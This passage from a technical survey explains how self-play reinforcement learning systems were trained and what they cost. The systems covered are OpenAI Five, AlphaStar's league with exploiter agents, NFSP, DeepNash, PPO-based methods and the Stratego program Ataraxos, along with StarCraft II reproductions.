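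The comparison is imperfect. The August version had trained on an older edition of Dota 2, which put it at a disadvantage in the 99.9% test, and OpenAI had already revised the system six times between June and early August. Three days after the defeat, the team enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, so one of the most important later changes was itself an increase in scale. But these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, so knowledge probably accounts for a substantial share of the saving. Measuring that share would require training the June 2018 design unchanged to champion strength, which OpenAI didn't do.

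This counts against the strong reading of OpenAI's claim. More training clearly helped, and OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* has since reported the same pattern for language models. But PPO was unchanged and the computation was nearly equal, so the design of the rest of the system seems to have made the difference between losing to professionals and beating world champions.

Training a Dota 2 agent was still expensive with a better design. Rerun used 512 optimiser GPUs for 55 days, which would cost about $1 million at the $1.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. That is about 7,000 times the training cost of Pluribus, and it excludes the machines that played the games.

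## League training in StarCraft II

OpenAI Five learned mainly by playing against the latest version of itself, but DeepMind needed a more elaborate method for StarCraft II. Vinyals (2017) reported in *StarCraft II* that agents trained on the full game made no significant progress, and DeepMind later wrote that even training against a mixture of all previous strategies had not produced strong agents. DeepMind solved this by training twelve agents at once, using nine of them only to improve the other three.

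### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose StarCraft had only four strategies. An early attack usually beats economic expansion, expansion beats early defence, and early defence beats the attack. The fourth, an all-round strategy, has a small edge over each of the others. The table gives invented win rates for each strategy on the left against each one at the top.

| | Attack | Expand | Defend | All-round |
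|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Expand | 20% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Defend | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| All-round | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

If a program starts with the attack and always switches to the best reply to its latest strategy, it will move to defence, then expansion, then back to the attack. Each version beats the one before it 80% of the time, but the program never finds the all-round strategy, which beats all the others.

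Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any such game is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each strategy has a rating and the higher rating wins. In the cyclic part, every strategy's wins and losses cancel out. Here the all-round strategy's rating is 10 points above the others, and the cycle adds or subtracts 30 points when two of the other three meet. Self-play works well if ratings dominate, because a version that beats its predecessor then also beats all earlier versions. It can fail if the cycle dominates, as in this example.

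### Fictitious play and response oracles

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new strategy against an equal mixture of all the previous ones. Against an equal mixture of attack, expansion and defence, each of those three wins half its games and the all-round strategy wins 60%, so it is now the best reply. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of past strategies converges to an equilibrium. Convergence can be slow, partly because the same reply can come up repeatedly. For instance, if the first two strategies are attack and defence, the best reply to an equal mixture of them is defence again.

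Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this idea as policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start with one policy, such as random play.
2. Play all the policies found so far against each other and record the results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
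4. Train a new policy against that mixture with reinforcement learning, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines the method. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the circular search described above. Double oracle uses the equilibrium of the table as the weights. Starting from the attack, it adds defence and then expansion. The equilibrium of those three is to play each a third of the time, and the best reply to that mix is the all-round strategy. The search then ends because no strategy beats the all-round one.

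Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, but in the worst case it has to find every strategy first. The training in step 4 also takes a lot of computing power, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) is a recent variant of PSRO, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies.

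Balduzzi and colleagues tested several versions of PSRO on games in which players divide limited resources between battlefields. Equal weights performed about as well as equilibrium weights, and both did far better than self-play. A new version did better still by training agents to improve on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. These games are highly cyclic, though, and self-play performs worst on such games.

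### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate people by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. That is about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against the game's "elite" built-in bot from 87% to 96%. After this training, and before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

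The network also received a summary of the strategy in each game, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The team could make the same network play many different openings by changing this summary.

The agents then trained by reinforcement learning, receiving +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for a draw, with no discount for time. Unlike OpenAI Five, they got no reward for gathering resources or destroying buildings. Instead, the team used human play to guide exploration, penalising an agent for moving too far from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarding it for following an opening taken from a human game. Without this guidance, an agent that had learned to fight with ground units would have little reason to try aircraft, because it would handle them badly at first and lose.

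The league had three types of agent. The table shows how they differed; a "step" is one decision by the agent.

| Type | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joined the league | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), and past players that were causing it trouble (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
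| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents, with some games against their older copies if it was winning under 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

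The main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and the league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. Neither type had to play well in general. Resetting them restarted their training from human play, so they were more likely to find a new weakness than to get better at exploiting an old one. The learning system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. By the end of training, the league contained almost 900 players.

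An earlier league, which produced the version that beat TLO and MaNa, had no separate class of exploiters. DeepMind gave the agents individual objectives, such as beating one competitor or building more of a certain unit. A prototype of that system that had a limited camera view and only seven days of training lost an exhibition game to MaNa.

### Choosing opponents

Fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which picks harder opponents more often. The probability that agent A plays past opponent B is

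f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers every candidate opponent C. The usual choice of f was

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

with a larger p concentrating more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they appear in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games.

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) matters most for rare but effective counter-strategies. If an agent trains against 900 players equally often, one opponent that always beats it lowers its average win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so training does little to correct the weakness. PFSP keeps matching the agent against that opponent until the agent learns to beat it.

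An opponent can also be too strong to learn from. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore used f(x) = x(1 − x), which gives the most weight to opponents of similar strength. With this weighting, an agent would face the three opponents above in 18%, 50% and 32% of its games.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's components by removing or changing them. The first table gives Elo ratings, which measure strength against a set of test agents. In the first three rows, the last column estimates how well the whole league performs against the best mixture of agents from an opposing league. In the other rows, that column gives the agent's win rate against the past version it beat least often, averaged over training.

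| What varied | Version | Elo | Robustness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| | With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| | With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |
| Opponents | Fictitious play | 1,143 | 69% |
| | PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| | Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| | Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced a surprisingly strong agent, rated much higher than agents trained with either form of fictitious play. Adding PFSP to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points, but it made the agent better at beating its past versions. With self-play alone, the agent lost more than half its games against the past version that gave it the most trouble. Adding exploiters raised the rating by another 284 points. Under the paper's rating formula, an agent trained with exploiters would win about two-thirds of its games against one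 trained without them.

The second table shows the effect of human data.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human openings | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data scored below the 418 rating of the game's "very easy" bot. When training started from imitation of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the later gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training.

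One of the largest effects came from a small change to the value function, the part of the network that predicts who will win. During training, Vinyals and colleagues gave it the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. This improved its predictions, which made it clearer which actions had helped. The agent had no unfair advantage in real matches, because the part that chose actions never received the opponent's observations and the value function was not needed during play. The agent won 82% of games against a fixed set of opponents when trained with the extra information, compared with 22% when trained without it.

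All of these experiments ran at reduced scale. They used one map and only games between two Protoss players, and the league and reinforcement learning experiments stopped after 10 billion steps. In the full run, each agent's learning system could process about 190 billion steps in 44 days, although it used each piece of data twice, so 10 billion steps is roughly 5% to 10% of a full agent's training. In the value function test, agents also trained against fixed opponents instead of a league.

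The human data result is the hardest to extrapolate to longer training. The experiment shows only that an agent starting from random play was far behind early on. Such an agent might have caught up over a longer run, as OpenAI Five did in Dota 2 with the help of hand-designed rewards, though DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of this in StarCraft.

### How much variety a game needs

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a general explanation for why leagues help. It represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, with stronger strategies higher up and the width at each height showing how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle because there are many more ways to be mediocre than to play perfectly or lose every time.

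Part of the argument is a theorem about how long cycles can be. Players could use harmless moves to send each other messages before the game is decided. Each player could send the number of their strategy, look up in a list which of the two strategies is supposed to win, and play accordingly. If each player can send n bits, then 2^n strategies can follow any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies, Go at least 2^1000, and ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2 at least 2^36,000. No sensible player would use these strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that games have the shape of a spinning top.

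They looked for the shape in small board games, such as Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, using about 1,000 search programs of varying strength for each game. They found the equilibrium among all the programs, set aside the group of programs it used, and repeated the process with the rest. These groups were largest at middling strength. In a second experiment, a simple learner kept a population of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but above a critical size they nearly always reached the best ones.

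If this account is right, a program that starts high on the spinning top needs fewer training partners, because it has already passed the widest part. Imitating people would then have reduced the variety that AlphaStar's league had to supply. OpenAI Five fits this account less well, because it started from random play and beat the world champions without exploiters. But some teams beat it more than once, so its simpler training may have left weaknesses of the kind that exploiters are trained to find.

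The StarCraft evidence for the spinning top is weak. It comes from AlphaStar's league, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that it describes the league rather than the game. The earliest agents lost to almost everyone partly because all later agents had trained to beat them. The cycles also depend on how DeepMind trained the players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, or about 2.5% of all possible trios, and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters are specialists by design, so cycles that involve them are weak evidence of how often ordinary StarCraft strategies form cycles.

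Human games provide more independent evidence. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games played on the website Lichess, with the most cycles at middling ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in xiangqi (Chinese chess). But most players have middling ratings, so there are fewer games at the extremes. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) found in simulations that the more cycles a game has, the more data it takes to measure them accurately. Uneven data could therefore explain part of the pattern.

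In some games, variety remains important even among the strongest players. In the battlefield game Blotto, stronger play requires mixing more strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar pattern in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Kuhn poker is far too small to establish what happens in hold'em, but the finding fits the importance of mixed strategies in poker. It also suggests that a method that relies on variety becoming less important near the top would suit poker badly.

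*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared deep learning methods in over 7,000 training runs. Methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did not outperform general ones such as PPO. This undermines the assumption that self-play needs game-theoretic algorithms whenever players have hidden information. It doesn't show that AlphaStar could have done without its league, because the five games tested were small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly.

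### Was AlphaStar a brute-force result?

AlphaStar used a great deal of hardware. The higher of the two cost estimates given earlier, $3.2 million, is probably right, because Vinyals and colleagues describe eight-core TPUs, which matches a board rather than a single chip. That figure leaves out the processors that ran StarCraft. Each agent played 16,000 games at once on the equivalent of 4,200 CPU cores. Twelve agents over 44 days would have used about 53 million core-hours, more than three times as many as Libratus. At the price per core-hour used for Pluribus's $144 estimate, that adds about $600,000.

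The league trained twelve agents in parallel, which multiplied the cost by twelve. It had one main agent for each of the three races, and each main agent had three exploiters. Three-quarters of the computation therefore went to exploiters, which never played the public. Training a single agent would still have cost about $320,000, more than 2,000 times the cost of Pluribus. The league explains only a small part of the cost gap with poker, most of which comes from the amount of play that each agent needed.

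More hardware alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Changes to the network's design raised its win rate against the elite bot from 0% to 87%, even though it imitated the same human games. The better-informed value function also needed no extra games. AlphaStar's success can't be explained by algorithms and computing power alone, because human replays gave it a start that reinforcement learning might have taken a very long time to reach. This method would be unavailable in a game that few people play.

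The exploiters make that division even harder to apply, because they are an idea that depends on more computation. Better search allowed Pluribus to use a blueprint that needed much less computation, whereas each exploiter took as much computation to train as a main agent. If the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters used more computation in the tests, which may account for some of their advantage. Vinyals and colleagues don't report whether main agents alone would have done as well with four times as much training.

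## Reinforcement learning without poker's special methods

The programs that beat poker professionals used regret tables, abstractions and search methods designed for hidden information. If a general learning algorithm could play as well with as little computing power, those methods would not explain why poker needed so little. Researchers began testing general methods on small poker games before Libratus played its match, and later moved to Stratego, a board game with far more hidden information than poker.

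### Networks in place of tables

CFR and fictitious play both approach equilibrium through the average of all the strategies used so far. A program with a table can store that average, but a neural network overwrites its old strategy as it learns. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, solved this problem with a second network. Their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), trains two networks at once:

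- The best-response network learns by trial and error to beat the opponents' average play.
- The average network learns to imitate everything the best-response network has done since training began.

An agent plays about 90% of its training hands with the average network and 10% with the best-response network. The best-response hands give the average network new behaviour to imitate. These examples have to represent the whole of training, and learning broke down when Heinrich and Silver kept only the recent ones.

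NFSP's first test was Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and 936 information sets. Its exploitability fell to 0.06, about what exact fictitious play reaches after 1,000 passes through the game. DQN, a standard algorithm that always takes the action it rates highest, stayed highly exploitable, and averaging its past play didn't help.

In two-player limit hold'em, NFSP lost to the top three programs from a 2014 competition by 14, 17 and 52 mbb/g, with margins of error of about 9. Heinrich and Silver call this competitive with superhuman programs, which is a fair description for a method that started with no knowledge of poker. But the version they tested always took its most probable action. This reduced its losses to one of the three programs from about 50 mbb/g to 20, but it also made NFSP predictable, and an opponent who studied its play could probably have won much more.

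Deep CFR keeps CFR's regret calculation but replaces its table with a neural network. The program plays sampled hands, calculates regrets, and trains the network to predict them from the cards and the betting. The network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so nobody has to sort hands into groups. A second network learns the average strategy by imitation, as in NFSP.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works less well in long games. Deep CFR tries every action available to the player whose regrets it is updating, which takes too much computation when there are many options at each of hundreds of moves. Later versions sample a single action at each step and correct for this by dividing the result by the probability of the sampled path. If a program chooses among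 three equally likely moves 20 times, it has to multiply the result by about 3.5 billion. Estimates that vary this much are very hard for a network to learn from.

AlphaHoldem, a 2022 program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, learned heads-up no-limit hold'em without CFR, through self-play with a modified form of PPO. Its developers reported that it trained for three days on one computer and beat Slumbot and a reconstruction of DeepStack. If so, general reinforcement learning can produce a strong poker program on about as little hardware as Pluribus used. But these wins don't show that AlphaHoldem could match Libratus, because neither program it beat searches for weaknesses in an opponent's play.

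### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and games often last hundreds of moves. One side's pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later, stronger Stratego program. Poker's search methods track every hidden possibility, so they can't handle that many.

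DeepMind's program, DeepNash, therefore did no search in training or in play. It learned entirely from self-play, using a method called regularised Nash dynamics to stop its strategies from going round in circles. The method gives each player a reference policy and changes the reward for each action to

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b))

Here r is the ordinary reward, a is the player's action, and π and π_ref are the player's current and reference policies. The last term is the same quantity for the opponent's action b. The formula penalizes a player for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does and gives the opponent the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The size of the penalty scales with η.

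Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Without the penalty, the players would keep switching between heads and tails. The penalty gradually stops this switching, but play settles at a compromise between equilibrium and the reference. The method then uses that compromise as the new reference and repeats the process. In their example, η is 0.2 and both players' initial reference strategies choose heads almost every time. The later rounds below follow from the same formula.

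| Round | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. DeepNash applies the same three steps with a neural network and a fixed number of updates per round. Afterwards it removes very improbable moves, because such a network gives even terrible moves a small probability.

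DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which put it third on both the annual and the all-time leaderboards. Sokota and colleagues argue that these rankings overstate its strength. Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and only 25 players appear in the final 2022 ranking. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to hunt for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. Sokota and colleagues were promoting a rival program, but the championship results support their view that DeepNash was a strong expert rather than the best player in the world.

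At first, training without poker's special methods was very expensive. DeepNash trained on 1,024 third-generation TPU nodes for what one author recalls as two to three months. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, or about $2 per node-hour, which suggests that they counted each node as one chip. If each node was one chip and ran at the 33% efficiency assumed earlier for AlphaStar, DeepNash used 2 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three to five times as much as OpenAI Five.

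### Why earlier tests may have underrated PPO

A simpler way to stop the cycling is magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023. Each update moves to the policy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The first term is the expected value of the action. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The second term therefore pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" policy ρ, which might choose all actions equally often. The third term keeps the new policy close to the current policy π_t. α sets the strength of the pull, and η sets the size of the step.

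Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO already had a version of each term. It maximises reward, it usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and its clipping removes the incentive for large updates. They suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers hadn't tuned it.

Testing this required a reliable measure of playing strength. Most earlier papers had either calculated exploitability in games as small as Leduc or played programs against each other in larger ones. Results from very small games may not carry over to large ones, where a program must handle situations it has never seen. Head-to-head results are hard to interpret when programs beat one another in cycles. Rudolph and colleagues instead wrote software that finds the strategy that does best against a given program in games with 6 to 27 million information sets, usually in 30 to 90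 seconds. The games were liar's dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

The study compared seven methods. Four were NFSP, PSRO, regularised Nash dynamics, and ESCHER, a neural version of CFR. The other three were PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent, which are general policy-gradient methods that adjust a policy directly towards actions that turned out well. The study tested each method in each game with 50 randomly chosen settings, running each setting three times. It then did ten new runs of each of the five best settings, so that a lucky first result couldn't decide the comparison.

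The three policy-gradient methods did about equally well. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics sometimes matched or nearly matched them, but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most.

A low entropy bonus probably explains much of why PPO looked worse before. The policy-gradient methods did best with a bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Those defaults suit single-agent problems, where one best action is often enough, but in a game with hidden information, a policy that stops randomising too early becomes easy to exploit. The rival methods also have weaknesses. NFSP and PSRO must keep learning new best responses. ESCHER avoids the huge correction factors of other neural CFR methods by sampling moves uniformly, so it spends much of its time on positions that good players never reach.

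*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach an equilibrium through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. The proof concerns the equilibrium of a game with an added penalty, and it guarantees that some policy during training gets close to that equilibrium, but not that the last one does.

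Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that their results are conclusive. They tested one version each of PSRO, fictitious play and neural CFR, and left out Deep CFR itself. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, when the methods still seemed to be improving.

Tabular CFR remains far more accurate wherever the table fits in memory. On hidden tic-tac-toe, where a win is worth 1, discounted CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0004 after 512 iterations, while magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 after 10 million steps. Libratus and Pluribus both used tabular CFR. The experiments therefore show that policy gradients are a better way to train networks than the neural versions of game-theoretic algorithms that were tested, but not that PPO could have matched Pluribus for $144.

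Evidence from larger games has since appeared. Sokota and colleagues applied the approach to Stratego, and Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) applied it to a real-time strategy game in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*.

### How Ataraxos learned

The Stratego program, Ataraxos, was built by a university team that includes four of the researchers who compared policy gradients. One network, with 12.6 million parameters, arranges the pieces, and another, with 14.7 million, moves them. Both start from random play and learn by playing the current version of themselves, without a league or human games. Training uses PPO's clipping formula with the same limit as OpenAI Five, plus penalties like those in magnetic mirror descent.

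The main innovation is to reduce the penalty for departing from the magnet and the size of the updates together. For moves, the magnet randomly picks one of the player's movable pieces and then one of that piece's legal moves. In training round n, the penalty's strength is 0.05/n^0.3, which falls from 0.05 to 0.002 over about 42,000 rounds. The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, falls by a factor of 20.

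Early in training, a strong penalty pushes the policy towards randomness, which keeps large updates from causing cycles. As the penalty weakens, the policy can become more precise, and smaller updates keep it stable. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Weakening it too fast brought quick gains, but the program soon lost its randomness, learned little more and was often easy to exploit.

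Ataraxos also learns only from moves whose estimated advantage, positive or negative, is among the largest quarter and at least 0.01 in size, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. This made each training round about 2.5 times as fast, reduced the number of games needed and improved the final result. Sokota and colleagues can't yet explain the last two effects. One possibility is that most Stratego moves barely affect the outcome, so their estimated advantages are mainly noise.

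Removing either of the two gradual reductions, or the filtering, made the program noticeably weaker in tests with three runs each.

### Search as one more learning step

DeepNash had to go without search, but Ataraxos found a way to use it. After self-play training, the team trained a third network, with 57 million parameters, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It predicts them one at a time, taking earlier guesses into account, so it can produce plausible complete arrangements without listing all the possibilities. During a game, Ataraxos then chooses each move as follows:

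1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. It tries each legal move against these arrangements and plays on for 40 moves in total, using the move network for both sides. It does this about 1,000 times.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each legal move.
4. It applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the network's policy and picks a move at random from the resulting probabilities.

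Suppose the network would play move A 10% of the time and move B 90%, but search estimates that A's value is 0.02 higher, which means a one-percentage-point better chance of winning. If the magnet gives the two moves equal probability, the update raises A to about 25%. Updates in training have to be smaller, because changing the network for one position also affects its play in others.

Poker search calculates how much the opponent could earn with each hand they might hold. Ataraxos instead estimates how well its moves would do if both sides played like its own network. Its search can therefore go wrong if it relies too heavily on those estimates, as the following tests show, with strength measured in Elo points.

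| Version | Seconds per move on one GPU | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Search 10 moves ahead, 200 tries | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Search 40 moves ahead, 1,000 tries | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| The same, assuming the opponent plays randomly | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| The same, without the penalty for departing from the network's policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search adds 123 points, enough to score about 67% against the version without search. Without the penalty in the last row, the program plays much worse with search than with none, because the search learns to exploit quirks of the program's own network that other opponents don't share. More thinking time also helps only up to a point, because the search imitates a single training update.

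### Results against people

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn.

The match took three weeks, and Niemeijer earned $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Twenty games is a small sample, but the test conditions were much better than those DeepNash faced on Gravon. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

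The team used the same approach for Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. Even without search, the program won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, though it only narrowly beat Niemeijer, 26–21. With search, it beat him 31–14. Most of its strength therefore seems to come from self-play training rather than search. Related programs set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The approach is thus more general than the methods that won at poker, although it still needs a fast and accurate simulator.

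### What Ataraxos cost

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and time | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |

The four-day run trained the network that guesses hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues calculate that, excluding this run, Ataraxos took about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost, 1/30 of its games and 1/100 of its training examples.

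Better chips reduce the cost of each game, but not the number of games a program needs. Playing fewer games accounts for a 30-fold saving, and filtering, which sped up training rounds, accounts for another 2.5-fold. That leaves a factor of about seven for newer chips, a very fast simulator and differences between the networks. Most of the 500-fold saving therefore came from better learning methods. This could overstate the improvement in methods if DeepNash had stopped improving long before its run ended, but Ataraxos also finished much stronger, which suggests an even larger improvement.

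The saving over the esports systems is smaller in FLOP than in dollars. The two runs used 128 GPU-days, or 1.1 × 10^7 GPU-seconds. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format that Ataraxos used, so the runs used at most 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. At 33% of top speed, the total would be 3.6 × 10^21.

The size of the move network gives a second estimate. The network processes 93 items per position, one for each usable square and one for predicting the result. It has 14.7 million parameters, and each uses two operations per item, so choosing a move takes 2 × 14.7 million × 93, or 2.7 billion operations. Learning from a position takes about three times as many.

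- Playing: 208 billion moves × 2.7 × 10^9 = 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP
- Learning: 50 billion examples × 8.2 × 10^9 = 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP

Together these come to about 10^21. If the GPUs that trained the guessing network worked at the same rate, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^21. The table compares these figures with OpenAI Five's 6.7 × 10^22.

| What the Ataraxos figure covers | FLOP | OpenAI Five's total as a multiple |
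|---|---|---|
| All GPUs at top speed | 1.1 × 10^22 | 6 |
| All GPUs at 33% of top speed | 3.6 × 10^21 | 18 |
| Operations the networks needed | 1.1 × 10^21 | 60 |
| Learning only | 4.1 × 10^20 | 160 |

The last row is the closest match, because OpenAI Five's total also covers only learning. Ataraxos therefore probably used one to two orders of magnitude less computation than OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five cost at least 400 times as much, and perhaps more than 1,000 times as much, even counting only the GPUs it used for learning. The gap in cost is wider than the gap in computation mainly because the chips of 2025 do far more arithmetic per dollar than those of 2018 and 2019.

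Ataraxos looks less economical when compared with the poker programs. It cost about 55 times as much as Pluribus and used hundreds of times as much computation, even assuming Pluribus's processors ran at top speed throughout. It also used about twice as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for Libratus, but cost less than a twentieth of Libratus's estimated price.

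## Cheaper StarCraft, MOBA and strategy-game agents

Ataraxos made self-play far cheaper in Stratego, but that result may not carry over to StarCraft II or Dota 2. A more direct test of whether the esports systems needed so much hardware is whether another team matched their results with less. In a true reproduction, the other team's agent would play the same game under the same restrictions, face comparable opponents and do about as well.

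Matching AlphaStar means playing all three races with a camera view and a limited speed of action, the conditions that Google DeepMind (2019) stressed. AlphaStar's network could usually beat the game's built-in "elite" bot after imitation alone, so beating the built-in AI is not enough. Liu, Pang and colleagues used very little computing power to train an agent that beat the built-in AI, partly by having it choose among sequences of actions taken from expert play (*On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, 2022). Their result is little evidence of how much computing power AlphaStar should have needed to reach its strength.

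### StarCraft II

Three teams came closer. In *SCC* (2020), Wang, Song and colleagues at the Beijing company inspir.ai trained an agent called StarCraft Commander. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent tried to make AlphaStar's method work with less hardware. Another Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues, built ROA-Star in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). The costs below use the same rates as earlier estimates, $1.50 per GPU-hour and 1.16 cents per core-hour. AlphaStar's cost includes the processors that ran the game.

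| | AlphaStar | SCC | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | All three | Terran only | Zerg only | Protoss only |
| Maps in self-play | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human games imitated | 971,000 | 105,034 | 309,571 | 120,938 |
| Accelerators | 384 TPUs | Number not reported | 144 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
| CPU cores | 50,400 | Number not reported | 13,440 | 18,400 |
| Training time | 44 days | 58 days | 57 days | 50 days |
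| Steps per second, main agent | 50,000 | 800 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| Estimated cost | $3.9 million | Unknown | $0.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Games against professionals | 10–1 (January 2019 version) | 4–0 | None | 35–30 |

None of the three meets the full standard. Each later agent trained by self-play on one map, playing only one race against that same race. None of the teams had access to the public ladder.

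SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each in June 2020. That is only four games, and SCC would have won all four one time in sixteen even if the sides had been evenly matched. Earlier versions had lost 3 of 20 test games against strong amateurs. SCC read the game's data directly instead of using a camera, and averaged around 400 actions per minute. Wang and colleagues call this rate comparable to that of top players, while Huang and colleagues object that SCC had no limit on its actions and was much faster than people.

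TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games, but none of its four opponents was described as a professional. The two Master-level players, who lost 24 of those games, specialised in other races.

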